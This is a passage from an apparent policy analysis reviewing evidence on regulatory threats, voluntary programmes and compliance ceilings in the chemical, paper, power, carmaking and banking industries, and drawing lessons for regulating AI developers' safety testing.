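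Other laws were probably one cause of the fall in releases of the 17 chemicals in the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Releases of one of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88 percent between 1988 and 1995. The EPA points out that companies also halved their releases of the other 15. But Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, note that Congress had classified the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies could expect binding standards for them. Some companies may have cut releases to prepare for rules they could not prevent.

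The EPA offered plants a six-year extension for complying with a new emissions standard if they cut their emissions before it proposed the standard for their industry. This was a fairly direct test of whether firms would act early to soften a law, and few seem to have taken up the offer. GAO found that the agency was processing 40 applications in September 1994. Industry representatives blamed the low uptake on the cost and complexity of the requirements and the short time allowed to meet them.

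Some industries responded strongly after the EPA issued binding standards. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examines five of the costliest rules from 1995 to 2000. Printers and paper mills made substantial cuts in emissions between the publication of the final rule and the compliance deadline, although the mills cut less than the EPA expected.

### Why studies of 33/50 disagree

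Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants with other firms in the chemical industry, correcting for firms' choice of whether to join. They found that participation significantly reduced releases. They also found that public recognition and the chance to avoid possible costs from lawsuits and mandatory rules gave firms strong incentives to join.

Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, compared plants' emissions before and after the programme, leaving out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. Participants that used a lot of trichloroethane, one of the two, would have looked successful in the earlier study even if the programme had no effect on them. According to Bi and Khanna's review, she found significant reductions in some industries but not others, and the results also depended on whether the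 chemicals went into air, water or land.

The EPA's totals exclude waste that a plant sent away for recycling, so a company could report a large cut without using less of a chemical. Whether such a cut counts as safety effort depends on what the recycler did with the waste.

Bi and Khanna report that a 2007 paper by Vidovic and Khanna, which covered more industries, found no effect once it allowed for cuts made before the programme and for changes common to all firms in a given year. But Innes and Sam (2008) also allowed for such changes and found that participation reduced emissions during the programme and in the three years after it.

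Bi and Khanna think part of the confusion arose because earlier researchers counted every plant owned by a participating company as a participant. In their data, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 took part. Using records for 12,463 plants from 1988 to 1995, they estimated that participating plants cut their releases at an annual rate 35 percent higher than the others. If other plants cut theirs by 10 percent a year, participants would cut theirs by 13.5 percent. The effect extended to the 15 chemicals that do not damage the ozone layer. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), confirms that participants cut releases faster and that company-level data make the effect look smaller.

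Nearly all of this effect came from plants that joined in the first year. The EPA had invited the largest polluters first, and they had the most to fear from regulators and bad publicity. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how companies that featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters immediately went to the EPA and promised to improve. Some participants may also have hoped for fewer inspections, although Innes and Sam note that the EPA denied offering this. The programme probably reduced releases somewhat, but it is a poor test of regulatory threats because the EPA never said it would seek a law if companies failed to meet the targets.

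### Responsible Care

The chemical industry was more openly worried about regulation when it created Responsible Care in 1989. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

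King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Large, well-known and relatively dirty firms were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, non-members improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, but members improved only about two points a year faster.

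King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that membership made firms worse. When they compared each firm only with its own record, members and non-members no longer differed by a statistically significant amount in how fast they improved relative to their industries. However, that test relied on the few firms that joined or left. They also had to estimate the size of many plants in earlier years. The safer conclusion is that they found no sign of members improving faster.

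Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. For companies with several plants, they predicted membership partly from conditions at the company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it should not directly change pollution at Dow's Louisiana plant. That reasoning fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana, although their statistical checks did not reveal a problem.

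They found no reduction in toxic air pollution per employee. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so any benefit was probably small. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants polluted 7 to 9 percent more than comparable plants. Employee numbers are an imperfect substitute for output, because a plant that automates will seem dirtier even if it pollutes no more, but other measures of pollution gave similar results.

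Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tested whether a core of firms made the necessary cuts while others free-rode, as can happen in Dawson and Segerson's model. They found little difference between large and small firms or plants. They could attribute a clear reduction to the programme at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

These results are evidence against Responsible Care, but they are weaker evidence on whether threats raised effort. Members and non-members faced much the same prospect of stricter laws, so comparing them cancels out any effect that the threat had on both. King and Lenox note that the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period they studied. Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).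 The threat of stricter laws could have contributed to that improvement even if Responsible Care, the industry's response to it, did not.

### When somebody can act on the threat

Nuclear power offers a contrast. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety, and Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its assessments of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

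There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation limited competition between them. But the main difference for a firm deciding whether to cooperate was that the nuclear regulator could already close its plant. The nuclear case therefore supports combining self-regulation with enacted law more than it supports holding off on legislation. More broadly, King thinks successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often use outsiders to check compliance (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business). By 2002, the chemical industry had added a security programme with third-party verification to Responsible Care.

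### The European carmakers' pledge

European governments have often attached explicit threats to voluntary agreements. Maxwell and colleagues note that companies commonly signed an agreement with the government and could expect regulation if they did not make the promised cuts. In 1998 European carmakers pledged to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and the European Union adopted binding limits in 2009.

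The pledge applied to an industry average, so each carmaker could hope its rivals would make the difficult changes. Enforcement was also slow, as Glachant's model would predict, and more than a decade passed between the pledge and the law. A carmaker that expected this delay had good reason to sign in 1998 and postpone the expensive engineering.

The same companies faced first a threat and then a rule, but any faster decline in emissions after 2009 was not necessarily due to the rule. The financial crisis and changes in fuel prices and car taxes also affected which cars people bought. In addition, official emissions figures came from laboratory tests, and the gap between those results and emissions on the road widened over time.

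Suppose, as an invented example, that the average car's laboratory result falls from 160 to 130 grams, while its emissions on the road go from 10 percent above that result to 30 percent above it. Road emissions then fall by only 7 grams, from 176 to 169, compared with 30 grams in the laboratory. A binding limit can widen this gap, because a carmaker that faces a fine has more reason to exploit weaknesses in the test.

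The pledge's failure is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a distant, collective threat than the later official figures are evidence for the rule. The threat may still have had some effect, since carmakers might have done even less without it.

### What better evidence would look like

In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review of the theory and evidence, Segerson (2018) notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. The nuclear case and the failure of Responsible Care while it lacked outside checks both fit that view, but neither shows how much effort a threat produces when no regulator yet has the power to act.

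To test whether regulatory threats raise effort, researchers would need to follow firms when the chance of a law changes for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as an unexpected election result. They would also need comparable firms that the law would not cover, and measurements that the firms could not easily manipulate. Records from several years before the threat would show whether some firms were already improving faster, as the 33/50 participants were.

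The period after a bill fails may be the most informative. If firms were acting only to forestall the bill, they should cut back on anything they can easily reverse. Continued effort is harder to interpret, because a factory rarely removes equipment it has already paid for. AI testing is easier to study because developers repeat it for each model. Knowing how many weeks each developer spent testing for biological weapons risk, before and after New York dropped its proposed ban in late 2025, would help researchers judge whether the prospect of the ban had been making developers more careful. Researchers would still have to account for the California law that took effect a few weeks later.

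## Do firms stop at the legal minimum?

One worry about a weak AI law is the ceiling effect. Applied to pollution, its simplest form predicts that a firm that wants to pollute more than the law allows will cut its pollution exactly to the limit, because further cuts cost money and avoid no penalty. It also predicts that a firm already below the limit will ignore tougher enforcement, because the firm has broken no rule.

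American paper mills offer a good test because each large mill reports its discharges into rivers every month, and researchers can compare these figures with the limits in the mill's permit. The two main pollutants are suspended solids and organic waste, which uses up oxygen in the water as it decays.

### Fines on other mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 mills using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds statewide. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that was. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

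These results show that fines improve compliance, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, then asked whether fines also affected mills that were already well within the law, using data on 251 mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004. On average, the mills discharged 38 percent of the organic waste and 31 percent of the solids that their permits allowed. Only about 1 percent of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

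In the year after a regulator fined one mill, average discharges in the state fell by about 7 percent, and most of this reduction came from mills that were usually well below their limits. Before adjusting for other factors, a quarter of the readings for organic waste were below 17 percent of the limit. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a fine lowered this cutoff by 2.6 percentage points. Near the top of the range, where mills discharged about 75 percent of the limit, the drop was 4.1 points.

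Both predictions of the simple ceiling effect are therefore wrong for these mills. The mills reported their own discharges, but employees who falsify the figures can go to prison, and reported discharges were no different when an inspector was present. When Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among mills, the fines' apparent effect almost disappeared, so a nationwide trend probably doesn't explain it.

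### Why a mill below its limit would cut further

A mill cannot fully control what it discharges, because the microbes that break down its organic waste work less well if the temperature or acidity changes. Mills aim below the legal limit because they would often exceed it if they aimed for it exactly.

Suppose a permit allows 100 units a month. A mill that aims for 80 units accidentally exceeds the limit in 5 percent of months, while one that aims for 60 does so in 1 percent. The lower target costs an extra $5,000 a month, and a penalty would cost $500,000, including the damage to the mill's relations with its regulator. If the mill expects regulators to penalise one violation in ten, the lower target reduces its expected penalties by $2,000 a month, which is less than the extra cost. If a fine on a neighbour raises that expectation to three in ten, the reduction rises to $6,000, and the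 mill lowers its target to 60 even though no rule requires it to.

Shimshack and Ward found that after a fine elsewhere in the state, mills at greater risk of an accidental violation cut their organic waste discharges more. About half of all organic waste violations came from mills that usually discharged less than half their limit, so keeping a wide margin was not just excessive caution.

The risk of breaking the limit on organic waste, rather than the limit on solids, explained why mills also cut solids. The same treatment removes both, so a mill that guards against violating one limit also reduces the other pollutant. A permit that covers several pollutants can therefore lead mills to cut some of them well below their limits.

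A mill may also build a larger treatment system than it needs because it fears stricter limits later. Shimshack and Ward mention this possibility but do not test it, and such investments happen too slowly to explain a response within a year. Their studies account for a change of about 7 percent but do not try to explain why mills stay so far below their limits in normal times.

This kind of overcompliance depends on the law, because the mill is trying to avoid breaking it by accident. A firm has no such incentive when it can be certain of meeting a rule. An AI developer knows whether it has published a safety framework and gains no legal protection from writing a better one than the law demands, which may be one reason some developers' compliance documents are thin.

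### Neighbours and stricter rules to come

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and conducted about 70 interviews, including some with mill managers. The nine North American mills where they could compare discharges with permit limits released, on average, 38 percent of the organic waste and 36 percent of the solids that their permits allowed.

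Managers often said they needed the local community's acceptance, which they called their "social licence". One mill spent $13 million on an odour control system that the law did not require. It had been receiving 300 to 350 complaints a year, but at the time of the interview it had received about 50 so far that year. In New Zealand, local people could also use a statute to challenge changes to a mill's permit, which could delay a project for years.

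Managers also expected the rules to become stricter. At one company, a Greenpeace protest at the head office made the front pages and persuaded senior managers to take pollution more seriously. Discharges of organic waste from the company's mill fell by a third between late 1990 and early 1994, then fell by almost half over the next two years. Discharges of solids fell rapidly before the mill received a new permit in November 1995. Gunningham and colleagues attribute the later cuts partly to the expectation of stricter rules.

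Two of the American mills were in the same state and had the same regulators, but one performed much better. It stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and close to several environmental groups. The other was the main employer in a small, remote town. It belonged to a larger company and seems to have had more money to spend, so differences in legal requirements or resources probably do not explain the gap.

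This evidence is limited because the researchers chose three of the mills for their excellent reputations and could not measure the strength of local pressure. Managers may also like to present themselves as good neighbours. *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that community pressure and self-regulation have had relatively modest effects. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that such pressure was generally weak and that regulation remained essential. Local pressure may be weaker still for AI, because residents can smell a pulp mill but cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

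Even mills that exceeded their permits were much less willing to do so when it was very expensive. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated pollutants far below the level the EPA later required. When pulp prices fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian firm lost money on chlorine-free pulp because customers would not pay extra for it. Gunningham and colleagues found that most mills used legal requirements as their main guide to expensive investments, which is consistent with the ceiling effect.

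A strict future requirement could lead firms to do more than current law requires. In 1991 British Columbia ordered its pulp mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds by the end of 2002. By 1998, the highest discharge from any mill in the province had fallen from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7. The fall was much larger than in the United States, which had no such rule, although Canadian mills also sold more to European customers who objected to chlorine.

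*Shades of Green*, the book from the same research project, describes steadily tightening standards as crucial to the mills' improvement. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), an article by the same three researchers, found large improvements over three decades and a narrower gap between leaders and laggards. It seems unlikely that the gap narrowed because the leaders got worse, since the mills improved so much overall. The finding therefore gives little support to a stronger version of the ceiling effect, in which a law leads the best firms to reduce their effort.

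### How a rule can create a ceiling

Power stations provide better evidence that firms stop at the legal minimum. A 1979 federal standard required most new coal-fired plants to use scrubbers to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) examined 180 scrubbers, 41 of which came under this rule. Of those 41, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide, and only 17 percent removed more. Nearly all the others were at plants with emissions low enough to qualify for a 70 percent requirement.

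In 1990 tradable permits replaced this requirement, with trading to begin in 1995. Of the 26 scrubbers in the sample that began operating under the new policy, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide.

Requiring a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide emitted gives a plant a reason to remove more of it. A plant that would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber emits 10,000 if it removes 90 percent and 5,000 if it removes 95 percent. The plant gained nothing from that extra cut under the old rule, but with permits it needs 5,000 fewer of them, which would be worth $500,000 a year at $100 each, close to the market price in the 1990s.

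The change also affected what inventors worked on. Popp found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not detectably improve how much pollution they removed. Four years after it was granted, an average patent saved about $4,000 a year for each scrubber, compared with average running costs of about $3 million. Patents from the 1990s also cut costs, but a typical year's patents also raised the share of pollution removed by about 1.6 percentage points. Inventors filed fewer patents after 1990, so counting patents alone would not have revealed the improvement.

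Popp considered whether the older inventions had improved removal but spread slowly because nobody needed them. Patents from before 1990 made almost no difference to removal, even when he allowed 17 years for them to have their greatest effect.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of trading. After 1990, many plants could switch to low-sulphur coal, so those that still bought scrubbers may have had the most to gain from removing more. The law also gave some plants extra permits for using technology that removed at least 90 percent. And 26 scrubbers is a small sample. But the cluster at exactly 90 percent is hard to explain without the rule, because the best scrubbers could already remove 95 percent by the end of the 1980s.

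A utility chooses a scrubber's removal rate when it orders the equipment, so it can aim for the required rate more precisely than a paper mill can control its monthly discharges. Local residents would also probably not notice the difference between 90 and 95 percent removal.

### When a fine becomes a price

A law might also reduce effort by changing how people think about an obligation. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but at first paid nothing for being late. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child collected at least ten minutes late.

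Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents continued to arrive late just as often. There was no similar increase at the four centres without a fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as payment for a service. Another is that they had not known what would happen if they were often late, and the small fine showed them that the consequences were mild. The second explanation could also apply to companies. If a developer had feared that a court would block its release, a law with a maximum fine of $1 million might reassure it.

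At the paper mills, fines had the opposite effect. The median fine in the 2008 study was only $9,000, but discharges fell across the state. The mills already had legal limits, and a fine showed them that the regulator was willing to enforce those limits and might punish them more harshly next time. A small fine can therefore strengthen or weaken an incentive, depending on what people expected before it.

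The day-care result is weak evidence about how companies behave. A parent decides alone and faces the teacher at the door, whereas a company usually has lawyers and accountants who already weigh the consequences of breaking rules. Some AI safety staff may make extra efforts out of conscience, and a legal checklist could give their managers an excuse to refuse that extra work. The experiment does not show how often that happens.

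### Which rules cap effort

How far a firm is likely to go beyond the legal minimum depends on what it gains by doing so. The examples below apply the evidence from pollution to possible AI rules.

| Rule | Legal or financial gain from doing more | Likely ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | None | Strong |
| Run a named test for eight weeks | None | Strong, at eight weeks |
| Keep dangerous answers below a set rate in inspectors' tests | Less risk of an accidental violation | Weak if regulators enforce the limit |
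| Meet a limit that tightens on fixed dates | A head start on the next limit | Weak until the last date |
| Pay a charge for each unit of measured risk | A lower charge | None at a fixed level |

Even the weaker ceilings depend on good measurement. A developer could train its model to pass the inspectors' tests without making it safer, and nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well enough to charge for it by the unit. A price also has little effect if it is too low. The review of the pulp and paper industry found that carbon pricing had only modest effects on the industry's emissions and technology.

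A legal minimum that firms treat as a ceiling may still be an improvement if they would otherwise do less. The scrubber rule held many plants at 90 percent removal, but some might have removed nothing without it. Other pressures can also push firms past the minimum. Banks, for example, often hold more capital than regulators require.

Studying permit changes could help researchers learn why mills stay below their limits. Suppose a mill discharges 38 percent of what its permit allows, and the regulator lowers the limit by a fifth. The mill still complies easily. If it cuts its discharges anyway, while similar mills with unchanged permits do not, it was probably keeping a margin against accidental violations. If it does nothing, local pressure or old investments are more likely explanations. Researchers would need to exclude cases where the regulator lowered the limit because the mill had already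 improved.

For AI, the stronger version of the ceiling effect would gain support if developers that had exceeded a law's requirements cut back their testing once it applied, while developers with models just below its computing threshold did not cut back. But so few companies train frontier models that one developer's change of strategy could decide the result.

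## Threats and minimum rules in finance

Financial firms leave a clearer record than factories or AI developers. A large American bank reports its fee income and capital to regulators every quarter, customers can see what it charges, and its share price reacts quickly to news from Washington. Since 1991, American financial firms have faced an unusual range of pressures, including a threat that never became law, a supervisor whose authority depended on the firms' consent, and a rule that Congress repealed before it took effect.

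### The 1991 threat to cap credit card rates

By 1991 the gap between credit card interest rates and short-term market rates was wider than ever. Members of Congress had introduced 11 bills to cap card rates in 1986 and 1987, but none left committee. Then, on 11 November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said at a dinner that he would like card rates to come down. Within days, and with little prior discussion, the Senate voted 74–19 to cap them at 14 percent, when the largest card issuers were charging 19.8 percent.

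The cap was a serious prospect for about a week. By 19 November, bank lobbyists had pressed the House of Representatives and the White House had retracted Bush's remark, so the bill was unlikely to pass. But many members wanted to study the market and revisit the cap in 12 or 18 months, and the press did not describe the risk as small until late April 1992.

Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, compared card rates after Bush's remark with the rates that earlier trends would have predicted. The national average had fallen by 0.5 to 0.65 percentage points more than expected within a year, and by 2.2 to 2.5 points more within four years. Stango also found that, among nearly 200 issuers, the 20 largest, which politicians had criticised most, made bigger cuts in 1992 than the others. The four estimates of the extra cut range from 0.5 to 1.3 points,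 and three are statistically significant.

The first-year fall was small compared with the 5.8 points that the Senate's cap would have taken off the largest issuers' rates. This fits the bargaining models, in which firms offer little to avoid a law that probably won't pass. However, the cap could have done harm that the voluntary cuts avoided. Investors feared that banks would respond to the cap by refusing credit to many customers.

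Card rates stayed low after the threat faded. Stango suggests the episode left issuers permanently more wary of Congress. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11 percent in a day, then recovered when the White House denied the rumour.

Competition is another possible explanation for the fall. AT&T and other companies from outside banking had begun to issue cards and compete hard on price, and better credit scoring let issuers charge safer customers less. About three-quarters of the four-year fall came after the first year, by which time the threat had eased, so competition may account for much of it. Stango agrees that the threat cannot explain the whole fall.

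Share prices help separate the two explanations. In the ten days after Bush's remark, shares in the large issuers lost more than 10 percent of their value, while the wider market lost nearly 4 percent. Stango also examined three rate cuts that issuers announced while the threat lasted. After these cuts were announced, the issuer's own shares rose by more than 10 percent on average and its rivals' shares by 4 to 6 percent. Similar cuts at other times had no statistically significant effect on either. A competitor's price cut is normally bad news for a company, so investors probably thought each cut made a cap less likely. Stango's published 2003 version reports the same overall pattern.

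These figures give a rare measure of free-riding. When an issuer cut its rates, rivals that did not cut theirs gained about half as much as it did. The issuer still gained the most, so free-riding did not remove its reason to act. But the result comes from only three announcements, and it weakens if the threat period includes another cut announced one day after Stango's cutoff.

### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

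Unlike the card issuers, which were trying to avoid a law, five large investment banks agreed to supervision that no American law required. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, already oversaw the brokerage subsidiaries of Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, but nobody supervised the parent companies. In 2004 the SEC offered to let a brokerage use mathematical models, instead of the standard formula, to calculate how much capital it needed if its parent let the SEC supervise the whole group.

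Each parent had to hold capital worth at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. Each parent also had to be able to survive for a year without unsecured loans, and had to open its books to inspectors.

According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the banks joined the voluntary American programme for two reasons. The new method of calculating capital favoured them, and an enacted European Union directive would have restricted their European business unless an American regulator supervised the whole group.

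Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, collapsed in March 2008. The inspector general found that it had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements through its final week. SEC officials knew that the bank had more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were understaffed and at times lacked expertise in those securities. They often discussed such risks but did little to make the bank reduce them. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before it finished inspecting them. The inspector general did not try to establish what caused the collapse, so the audit cannot show that firmer supervision would have prevented it.

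By late September 2008 the programme had almost no banks left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had announced that it would file for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008), who chaired the SEC, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the start.

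Blaming a lack of legal power was convenient for the SEC, whose officials had missed warning signs. A bank that can leave a supervision program is certainly harder to push. But the inspector general's expert found no evidence that officials had formally required Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008, or even informally pressed it to, which they could have done without more legal power. Britain's financial regulator supervised Northern Rock poorly even though it had statutory powers over the bank.

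Both failures suggest that a supervisor needs the will to act as well as the power. The SEC's programme is weak evidence about regulatory threats because officials did not threaten the banks with much. It better supports the view that access to a firm's records achieves little unless someone insists on changes.

### Why banks hold more capital than the rules require

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses before the bank's creditors lose anything. Banks often hold more capital than required, partly because they cannot fully control their losses, just as a paper mill cannot fully control its discharges.

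Suppose the minimum capital ratio is 10 percent and a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it holds $10.5 billion of capital, a loss of $1 billion puts it below the minimum, and it may have to sell new shares when investors trust it least. If it holds $12 billion, it can take the same loss and still comply.

Supervisors can also encourage banks to hold more capital than the minimum. Under the Basel II international standards, they were supposed to expect this of banks and to step in early if a bank was approaching the minimum. The SEC's programme followed those standards, but its officials acted as though they could not demand more capital while Bear Stearns's capital ratio was above 10 percent.

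A bank's lenders may want it to hold more capital than the regulator requires. By March 2008, investors demanded a yield on a recently issued ten-year Bear Stearns bond 4.6 percentage points above that on US government debt, up from about 3.6 points at issue. The inspector general concluded that the market did not consider the bank well enough capitalised, although it met the capital rule.

The SEC's liquidity test assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but in November 2006 Bear Stearns began planning for a crisis in which it might not be able to. By early March 2008 it held $21 billion in cash and easily sold securities, up from $7.6 billion in May 2007 and four times the $5 billion the SEC required. This is clear evidence against a ceiling effect, although the reserve was not enough for the bank to survive when lenders withdrew.

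A bank that keeps its capital above the minimum may also add capital when the minimum rises, even if it already meets the new one. If the minimum rises from 10 to 11 percent, a bank that wants to stay two points above it will increase its capital from 12 to 13 percent.

A high capital ratio also does not necessarily mean that a bank is safe. Before its collapse, Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of equity, which put equity at only about 3 percent of total assets. It could still report a capital ratio above 10 percent, largely because risk weighting counts many assets at a fraction of their value. The SEC's programme did not separately cap borrowing relative to total assets, a limit that would have been harder to meet through favourable risk weights.

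### Overdraft fees before and after a repeal

Overdraft fees allow a more direct comparison, because the threat became a rule and then largely disappeared. When an American bank covers a payment that takes a customer's account below zero, it often charges a fee, typically $35. If it refuses the payment, it may charge a separate fee.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, began publicly pressing banks about overdraft and non-sufficient fund fees in December 2021. CFPB's *Trends in overdraft/non-sufficient fund (NSF) fee revenue and practices* lists eight reports published by April 2024, some of which compared banks by name. The agency also increased its supervision, and financial institutions agreed to refund more than $240 million in fees that it considered unfair. Banks were therefore responding to enforcement of existing law as well as to the prospect of a new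 one.

According to the CFPB's *Overdraft/NSF Revenue in 2023 down more than 50% versus pre-pandemic levels*, banks' reported income from overdraft and non-sufficient funds (NSF) fees fell from $11.96 billion in 2019 to $5.83 billion in 2023. Pandemic stimulus payments, which left customers with more money in their accounts, probably caused most of the fall in 2020 and 2021. The agency attributes the lasting reduction to banks' own policy changes from late 2021. Capital One and Citibank abolished both fees, and Bank of America cut its overdraft fee to $10. Combined income from account maintenance and cash machine fees rose by only 1 percent, so the industry did not simply move the charges elsewhere.

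The totals are incomplete because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overdraft*, credit unions and smaller community banks do not have to report this income. The reporting banks still differ widely in size, so the table groups them by their 2021 income from the fees.

| Fee income in 2021 | Number of banks | Income in 2019 | Income in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200 million | 8 | $7,889 million | $3,305 million | −58% |
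| $50–200 million | 12 | $1,813 million | $735 million | −59% |
| $10–50 million | 47 | $1,217 million | $818 million | −33% |
| $2–10 million | 140 | $726 million | $682 million | −6% |
| Under $2 million | 410 | $320 million | $291 million | −9% |

As with credit cards, the most prominent companies made the largest cuts. Smaller banks attracted less attention, and the rule the CFPB eventually proposed covered only institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. A regulatory threat would explain this pattern, although large banks may also compete harder for customers who can easily switch.

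Banks stopped cutting overdraft fees while they were still under regulatory pressure. Their fee income was roughly flat in every quarter of 2023, which suggests that they had done as much as they intended to. In December 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have required more. A large bank could have charged a flat $5 or enough to cover its costs, but to profit from overdrafts it would have had to treat them as ordinary credit and disclose the annual interest rate. The agency expected the rule to save customers up to $5 billion a year.

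The rule would have taken effect in October 2025, but Congress repealed it that May under the Congressional Review Act. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap*, a National Consumer Law Center report (Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, 2026), describes how the CFPB's new leadership also withdrew guidance and reversed enforcement actions against abusive fees.

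Fees did not rise sharply after the threat lifted, which suggests that it was not the only thing holding them down. Reuters' *US overdraft fees jump at big banks amid regulatory, economic shifts* (2025) found that in the first nine months of 2025, overdraft income rose at 14 of the 20 largest retail banks that report such fees. The total for all 20 rose by only 2 percent, because income fell by 10 percent at Wells Fargo and 22 percent at Truist.

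BMO later became a clearer case of backsliding. It had cut its overdraft fee from $36 to $15 but raised it to $20 in 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026). It also lowered the amount customers could overdraw without a fee from $50 to $20. Capital One and Citibank still charged no overdraft fees.

In the third quarter of 2026, overdraft fee income reached $1.6 billion, its highest in four years (Gandel and Gillison (2026), in *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows*). At that rate banks would collect $6.4 billion in a year, reversing only about a tenth of the reduction they made between 2019 and 2023. The rise may not be due to the repeal. Economists saw it as a possible sign that households were short of money, and customers who overdraw more often pay more even if no bank raises its fee.

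Most of the voluntary reduction therefore outlasted the rule by more than a year. One reason may be that low fees can be good for business. Saunders and Sanchez-Adams quote Capital One as saying that abolishing the fees helped it attract and keep customers. The threat also had not disappeared entirely. A California law has capped the fees at $14 since January 2026, and overdrafts were an issue for the Democrats who won both houses of Congress that November.

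Voluntary cuts to overdraft fees were large and mostly lasted, but they still left customers paying billions that the rule would have saved them. These figures support a milder conclusion than that of Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, who argue that only binding rules can stop abusive overdraft practices. A legislator who had stopped at the threat in 2023 would have kept most of the savings from the voluntary cuts but missed the further savings from the rule.

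### How far this applies to AI

Most banks kept their overdraft fee cuts, which in theory were easy to reverse, perhaps because the public and their competitors were watching. Anyone can look up a bank's overdraft fee, and a customer who pays $20 instead of $15 will probably notice. If an AI developer cuts its biological weapons testing from eight weeks to three, its customers may never find out, so hidden safety work lacks this protection once the threat of regulation passes. A law requiring developers to publish how long they tested each model could provide some protection, though it would not ensure that they tested well.

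Card issuers and large banks seem to have responded most when politicians singled them out. This suggests that threats could work on frontier AI developers, which are few and all prominent. A smaller company that builds a dangerous model without attracting attention might respond as little as the small banks did.

Stango's share price method would be harder to use. Stango had to leave AT&T out of the tests because credit cards were too small a part of its business to affect its share price. The same problem would arise with Google, because its value depends on much more than whether a state delays its next model.

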